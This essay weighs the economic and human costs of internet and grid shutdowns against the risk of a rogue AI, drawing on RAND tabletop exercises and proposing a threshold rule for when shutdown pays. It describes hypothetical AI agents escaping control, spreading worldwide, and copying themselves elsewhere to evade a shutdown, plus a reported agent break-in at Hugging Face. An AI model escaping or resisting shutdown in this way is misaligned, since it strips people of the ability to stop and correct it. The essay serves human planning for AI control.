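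Payments may be the most expensive function to lose. InsurTech Insights reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated the US loss at $1.1 trillion. That scenario includes a long recovery, so a planned shutdown that left the data intact should cost much less.

Estimates of what it costs to lose the internet vary so much that some must be wrong. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the cost of deliberate shutdowns in 28 countries at $19.7 billion over more than 120,000 hours. That averages about $4 million a day, but the total includes cases where a government blocked only social media. Top10VPN also reviews tools for getting around shutdowns, so it benefits from alarming figures. The Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, estimates that one day without the internet would cost Italy close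 to $5 million. That is less than a thousandth of the more than $6 billion in goods and services Italy produces each day, which is hard to believe for a country where shops take cards and factories order parts online.

Iran is a better guide because its government actually cut international internet access, for 88 days from 28 February 2026, as Amjadi (2026) describes in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. An Iranian official estimated direct losses of $30–40 million a day and indirect losses of another $70–80 million, according to TRT Haber's *İran'da internet kesintisinin ekonomiye zararının günlük en az 30 milyon dolar*. Over 88 days, that comes to roughly $9–11 billion. Iran's economy produces something like $1 billion a day, so if the official was right, the shutdown cost about a tenth of output. The country was also at war, so the shutdown's effect is hard to isolate.

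If a worldwide shutdown also cost a tenth of output, the loss would be about $33 billion a day, or $100 billion over three days. This extrapolation is crude, and richer countries depend on the internet more than Iran does.

*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy communications minister, as saying that if Starlink's satellite terminals spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity instead of the internet. Hakami wanted to control people, but a government trying to isolate an AI system with satellite links could face the same choice. Cutting electricity would hurt its citizens far more than cutting the internet.

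### Losing the grid

The cost of a blackout depends mainly on how many people lose power and for how long. Oughton (2017) modelled four American blackouts, whose cost rose from $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day as the share of the population without power rose from 8% to 66%. The newer model by Oughton and colleagues gives much smaller totals because it predicts far fewer people would lose power. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to Virginia. It also cites a Japanese estimate, by Ishii and colleagues, of the cost of a day without power in the Kanto region around Tokyo.

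| Estimate | People without power | Loss per day | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oughton, smallest blackout | 26 million | $6.2 billion | $240 |
| Oughton, largest blackout | 215 million | $41.5 billion | $190 |
| Oughton and colleagues, once-in-250-years storm | 5.1 million | $1.81 billion | $350 |
| Verma and colleagues, the same kind of storm in Virginia | 535,000 | $231 million | $430 |
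| Ishii and colleagues, Kanto | 43 million | $130–160 million | $3–4 |

The American per-person figures are fairly close to each other, but this is weak confirmation because Oughton worked on all of them and used similar methods. The Japanese figure looks far too low, since it is only a few per cent of the region's daily output.

Real blackouts fall in between. The August 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in North America, and investigators estimated that it cost the United States $4–10 billion, or very roughly $80–200 per person for the whole event. After the April 2025 blackout in Spain, the country's main employers' association estimated a loss of €1.6 billion, about €33 per person, for an outage that lasted less than a day for most people.

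Estimates in the trillions assume a much longer disruption. *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, puts the worldwide loss from an extreme solar storm at $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $2.4 trillion. The model includes damage to satellites and supply chains, and in its two worse scenarios economies take up to four years to recover. *Lloyd's highlights risk of extreme space weather* (2025) calculates the expected loss, $17 billion, by multiplying the loss by its probability. Dividing $17 billion by $2.4 trillion gives a chance of such a storm of about 0.7% in five years, or 1.4% a decade, towards the low end of the published estimates for a Carrington-class storm.

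Blackouts also kill people. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found about 90 more deaths than expected in New York City during the 2003 blackout, which lasted little more than a day there. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled much of the Texas grid and left millions of homes without power in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths linked to the storm, most of them from cold.

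People who depend on ventilators or oxygen machines at home are in danger first, often within hours. Phone masts have batteries, but many run down in a few hours, and then people can't call an ambulance. Taps can run dry in tall buildings when the pumps stop. Hospitals have generators, so they are most at risk later, when they need fuel at the same time as everyone else.

### A simple rule

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *a* the share of that loss that a shutdown would avert, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. The shutdown is worth its cost if

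*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*aL*).

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so this is equivalent to about 770,000 deaths. If a shutdown costs $100 billion and averts 90% of the harm, it is justified when the chance of catastrophe is above 1.1%. If it averts only 10%, because most copies of the AI keep running, the chance has to be above 10%.

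The next table applies the rule to four measures. The first two costs are invented, the third is the extrapolation from Iran, and the last is the cost of 30 days of Oughton's largest blackout.

| Measure | Cost | Chance needed if it averts 90% | Chance needed if it averts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $10,000 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Withdraw one model for a week | $1 billion | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
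| Cut the internet worldwide for three days | $100 billion | 1.1% | 10% |
| Black out two-thirds of the United States for a month | $1.2 trillion | 14% | Never |

The last entry is "never" because the blackout would cost more than the $1 trillion of harm it averted, even if the catastrophe were certain.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares a shutdown with doing nothing, but a cheaper measure is usually available. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm. Isolating one data centre costs $1 billion and averts 60% of that harm, while a worldwide internet shutdown costs $100 billion and averts 90%. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, both measures avert more expected harm than they cost. But the internet shutdown averts only $60 billion more expected harm than isolating the data centre and costs $99 billion more, so isolating the data centre is the better choice. The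 internet shutdown becomes the better choice only when the chance of catastrophe is above 3.3%.

Timing also matters because people can restart a paused system but can't undo a catastrophe. If the system is spreading, waiting for better evidence also makes a shutdown less effective. If a day's delay reduced the share averted from 90% to 10%, a shutdown that was justified at a 2% chance of catastrophe would no longer be justified at that same chance.

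If the catastrophe were human extinction, any dollar figure for the loss would be arbitrary, and a large enough figure would justify a shutdown on almost any rumour. One way to limit this problem is to also count the catastrophic risks of the shutdown. Cutting off electricity across a continent for months could kill enormous numbers of people, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could start a war.

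False alarms are likely because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 suspicious cases is a real emergency, and that a warning system catches 90% of the real ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 11 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm triggered a $100 billion shutdown, the false alarms would cost about $1.1 trillion for each emergency caught. That would be worthwhile if the shutdown averted 90% of a $10 trillion loss, but not if it averted only 10%. People would also start to ignore the order after the second or third false alarm.

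The cause of an emergency may also be unclear. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that an AI system is behind an attack and a 70% chance that a hostile state is. Stopping the AI would avert 90% of the harm in the first case and perhaps none in the second, for an average of 27%. That raises the threshold for a $100 billion shutdown from 1.1% to 3.7%. The shutdown might even help the hostile state by disabling the defenders' computers.

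A wide outage can hurt people more than it hurts the AI system, in which case the share of harm it averts might be negative. For example, a regional power cut could leave the people searching for the system without phones or internet while data centres kept running on backup generators.

### RAND's exercises

In Smith and colleagues' four exercises in 2025, participants playing US officials faced this kind of decision. In the first half of the two-hour scenario, called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

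In all four runs, participants spent much of the first half discussing who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's immediate help to secure networks and stop the AI spreading. They also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

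Participants looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down such systems on a large scale. They also didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first or how unplugging it would affect the economy, so they couldn't have given values for *a* or *C* in the rule above.

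Once they knew an AI was responsible, participants considered counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the runs, they also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

These were discussions rather than experiments. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. In a real crisis, officials might act faster under pressure, or slower if their careers were at stake. But the attribution problem has since come up in a real incident, when Hugging Face could not tell at first that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in.

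### Small steps or a full stop?

Most people who have thought about shutdowns recommend starting with measures short of a full shutdown. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Monique Bhargava describes a graduated response that begins with slowing a system down and ends with switching it off. She says some companies already ask for such controls in their contracts with AI suppliers, because they can't switch off a machine that somebody else owns.

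Jackson proposes limits on how many actions an agent can take per hour, and ways to block agents' network traffic without blocking everyone else's. He also wants data-centre operators to be able to stop one customer's system without shutting down the whole centre. This is difficult at present because one misbehaving system is hard to pick out among all the other customers' systems.

In simulations of Virginia's grid, Verma and colleagues found that even a small shutdown can cost more than it saves if it disconnects the wrong section. They tested three methods of choosing a section to switch off for six hours during a solar storm to protect its transformers. Only one method saved more than it cost in all 12 simulated storms. It cost about $204,000 each time and avoided losses of up to $9.7 million a day. These savings are uncertain because the calculation assumes that a ruined transformer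 takes a year to replace and leaves out voltage collapse.

The strongest argument against starting small is that it could warn a system that resists shutdown. An agent that detected its connection slowing down might copy itself elsewhere before the next step. If investigators have evidence that a system is trying to escape, they should simultaneously cut its network connections and stop every copy they can reach. For an ordinary malfunction, slowing or pausing the agent is usually enough.

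### Making a shutdown cheaper

Preparing for a shutdown can also reduce its cost. If backups halved the cost of a $100 billion shutdown that averts 90% of the harm, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6%. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence. The threat to switch a system off would also be more credible, because a company has less reason to expect a shutdown order if it knows the country can't cope without its model.

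A backup model helps when one supplier fails, but not if the government has to stop several models at once, or if everyone switches to the same backup and overloads it. After the September outages, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester advised companies to also plan other ways of working.

Jackson recommends keeping older or manual ways of running infrastructure, even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also suggests that anyone who lets an agent manage their money should keep a separate account it can't access. RAND's participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a secure way to communicate if an AI had compromised the phone networks.

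Manual methods work only if people remember how to use them. A hospital could run one shift a month without AI, and a bank could process a day's payments with its older software. Staff could switch everything back on if these drills caused problems, and the results would show what a shutdown would break and replace some of the guesses in the tables above with measurements.

Backup power needs more careful planning, because it can either keep people alive or keep the AI system running. Governments could decide in advance who gets diesel in a long blackout. If hospitals and water companies got it before AI data centres, fewer people would die, and the data centres would stop sooner.
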